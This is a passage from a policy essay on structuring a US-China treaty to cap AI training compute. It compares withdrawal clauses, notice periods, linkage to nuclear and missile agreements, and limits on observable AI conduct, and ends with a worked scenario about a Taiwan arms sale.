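A fixed five-year term could tie an AI agreement to other weapons, because in the fifth year either party could demand concessions on those weapons in return for an extension, as the Trump administration did with New START in 2020. An AI agreement could instead renew automatically, like the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which renewed every five years unless one party gave notice at least six months before the end of a term. A government that wanted to keep that treaty did not have to bargain for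 it again.

### What withdrawal clauses do to linkage

Finke would also let a state leave during the five years if extraordinary events occurred, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind in AI, acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free to respond before that country catches up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

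The estimate depends on construction times, which could fall, and on members having no reliable warning of what outsiders are building. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is much stricter, requiring 12 months' notice and the departing state's help in ensuring that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards.

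A four-month notice period for leaving an AI treaty makes sense when the threat is a new data centre. Most other changes in the military balance are slower, since a country usually needs years to build submarines or missile defences. If negotiators let a party leave because of such weapons, they could require much longer notice for that kind of withdrawal only.

The wording of the grounds for withdrawal also matters. The Interim Agreement allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the agreement had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia's START II law, which the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* reproduces in translation, listed grounds so broad that almost any serious dispute could have qualified. They included an American exit from the ABM Treaty, a nuclear build-up by a third country, and threatening military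 decisions by the United States, NATO or any other state.

A narrower list of grounds for withdrawal could help a state that fears giving up too much. For example, an AI treaty might let China leave if the United States deployed more than an agreed number of missile interceptors. China would get some protection without a missile defence treaty, and the United States could still exceed that number if it accepted the risk that China would leave. This connection is weaker than a package because the AI treaty would continue unless China chose to leave, just as START outlasted the ABM Treaty.

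No clause can fully keep other disputes out. Helfer points out that arms control treaties, unusually, require a state to explain its withdrawal, but generally let that state judge whether its reasons are good enough. A state can also threaten to leave as a bargaining tool. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both.

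Notice periods make sudden exits less attractive, because a state's obligations continue until the period ends. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that exit clauses can attract members, because they let a state leave if circumstances change, while long notice protects it from others who would leave opportunistically. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also keeps a departing state bound while it is fighting a war. No country with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty, so the great powers would probably reject a similar clause for AI.

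Leaving a treaty can also harm relations on other subjects, whatever the text says. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified about 8% fewer treaties with that state, while countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. Schmidt found that the damage spread to other subjects only after exits from security and economic treaties. An AI treaty would probably count as one of these, so a state that left might find trade or nuclear agreements harder to reach. The evidence doesn't cover treaties between two countries, which end when either leaves.

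### Limiting conduct instead of capability

States could avoid much of this drafting by restricting AI's observable behavior rather than its capabilities. They might agree that autonomous ships will keep a certain distance from foreign warships, or that AI agents won't attack hospitals. Each side would give up little, so it would have less reason to ask for concessions on missiles or trade in return.

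China seems more willing to accept some of these rules than others. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) note that China declined in 2023 to sign an American declaration on responsible military AI that 55 countries endorsed, but joined the Lima statement on nuclear weapons a year later. They suggest a dialogue on military AI that builds on the Lima statement.

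The drawback is that others usually see a violation only after the harm. Inspectors might discover a forbidden training run while it was still under way, but if a government secretly let AI launch nuclear weapons, the first clear evidence might be a launch. Punishing violations afterwards can work when each one does limited damage and the parties expect to meet again, as with ships that sail too close to each other, but it is of little use against a single catastrophe.

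Advance notice can help with some military activities, but not with cyberattacks, because nobody will announce one. The protocol on peaceful nuclear explosions required at least 180 days' notice before anyone placed the explosives for a blast above 35 kilotons. Governments could similarly announce large exercises with autonomous weapons.

### The designs compared

The table applies four tests to each design. The AI part is assumed to be a cap on training unless noted otherwise. The answers are judgements based on the cases above.

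| Design | Can the scope be defined? | Can it be verified? | Does it survive a crisis elsewhere? | Does it compensate the side that gives up more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate AI treaty | Yes, if it covers all large training runs | Partly | Probably | Only with concessions on AI |
| Framework with protocols | Yes, one protocol at a time | Partly; depends on the protocol | Existing protocols probably do; new ones may stall | Only if later protocols follow |
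| Parallel talks, separate signatures | Yes, but twice | Partly, for each treaty | Probably, once both are in force | Yes, if both are ratified |
| Separate treaty with a promise of more talks | Yes; the promise is usually vague | Partly | Probably, though the further talks may not | Weakly |
| Entry into force tied to another treaty | Yes, but twice | Partly, for both treaties | Poorly before ratification | Yes |
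| Right to leave if other arms change | Yes, if the triggers are specific | Partly; some triggers are easy to count | Depends on the triggers | Partly, as insurance |
| Limits on observable conduct | Yes, for visible acts | Mostly after the harm | Often | Little to compensate |
| Single grand settlement | With great difficulty | Needs the most access | Poorly | Yes, most fully |

The designs for a training cap differ little on verification, because linking the cap to another treaty doesn't make chips easier to count. They differ most on the last two tests, and a design that does well on one often does badly on the other.

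### A Taiwan arms sale under two designs

Suppose the United States and China sign a cap on AI training in January. In April, Washington announces a large missile sale to Taiwan, and Beijing responds by suspending nuclear talks, as it did in 2024.

**Entry into force tied to a nuclear treaty.** The cap can't take effect until both countries ratify a treaty on nuclear warheads, which they are still negotiating in April. China can block the cap by stalling that treaty, without rejecting or even criticising the cap itself. Meanwhile, companies in both countries keep training larger models. If the talks resume a year later and training methods have improved sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the permitted compute will produce what would have taken six times as much in January. The negotiators may then have to renegotiate the limit.

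If the sale came after both treaties had taken effect, this clause would no longer matter. The risk is greatest between signature and ratification.

The cap could be a separate treaty that takes effect as soon as both countries ratify it. The treaty would include a promise to negotiate on warheads, and would allow withdrawal, with four months' notice, only over extraordinary events related to AI training. If both countries ratify it in March and China suspends the warhead talks in April, the cap and its inspections continue.

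China could still threaten to leave the agreement. It would have to explain how a missile sale related to AI training, which would be difficult unless the weapons relied on frontier models, though in practice China would decide for itself whether the explanation was good enough. It would then have four months to change its mind, as North Korea did in 1993 when it cancelled its first withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving would also free American companies, which are ahead, to train larger models. China might prefer a milder protest, such as delaying inspectors' visas, but a few months of delay could hide a forbidden training run.

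This design would make the cap much more likely to survive the sale. But China would have received only a promise about warheads in return for accepting the cap, and might have refused to sign in January.
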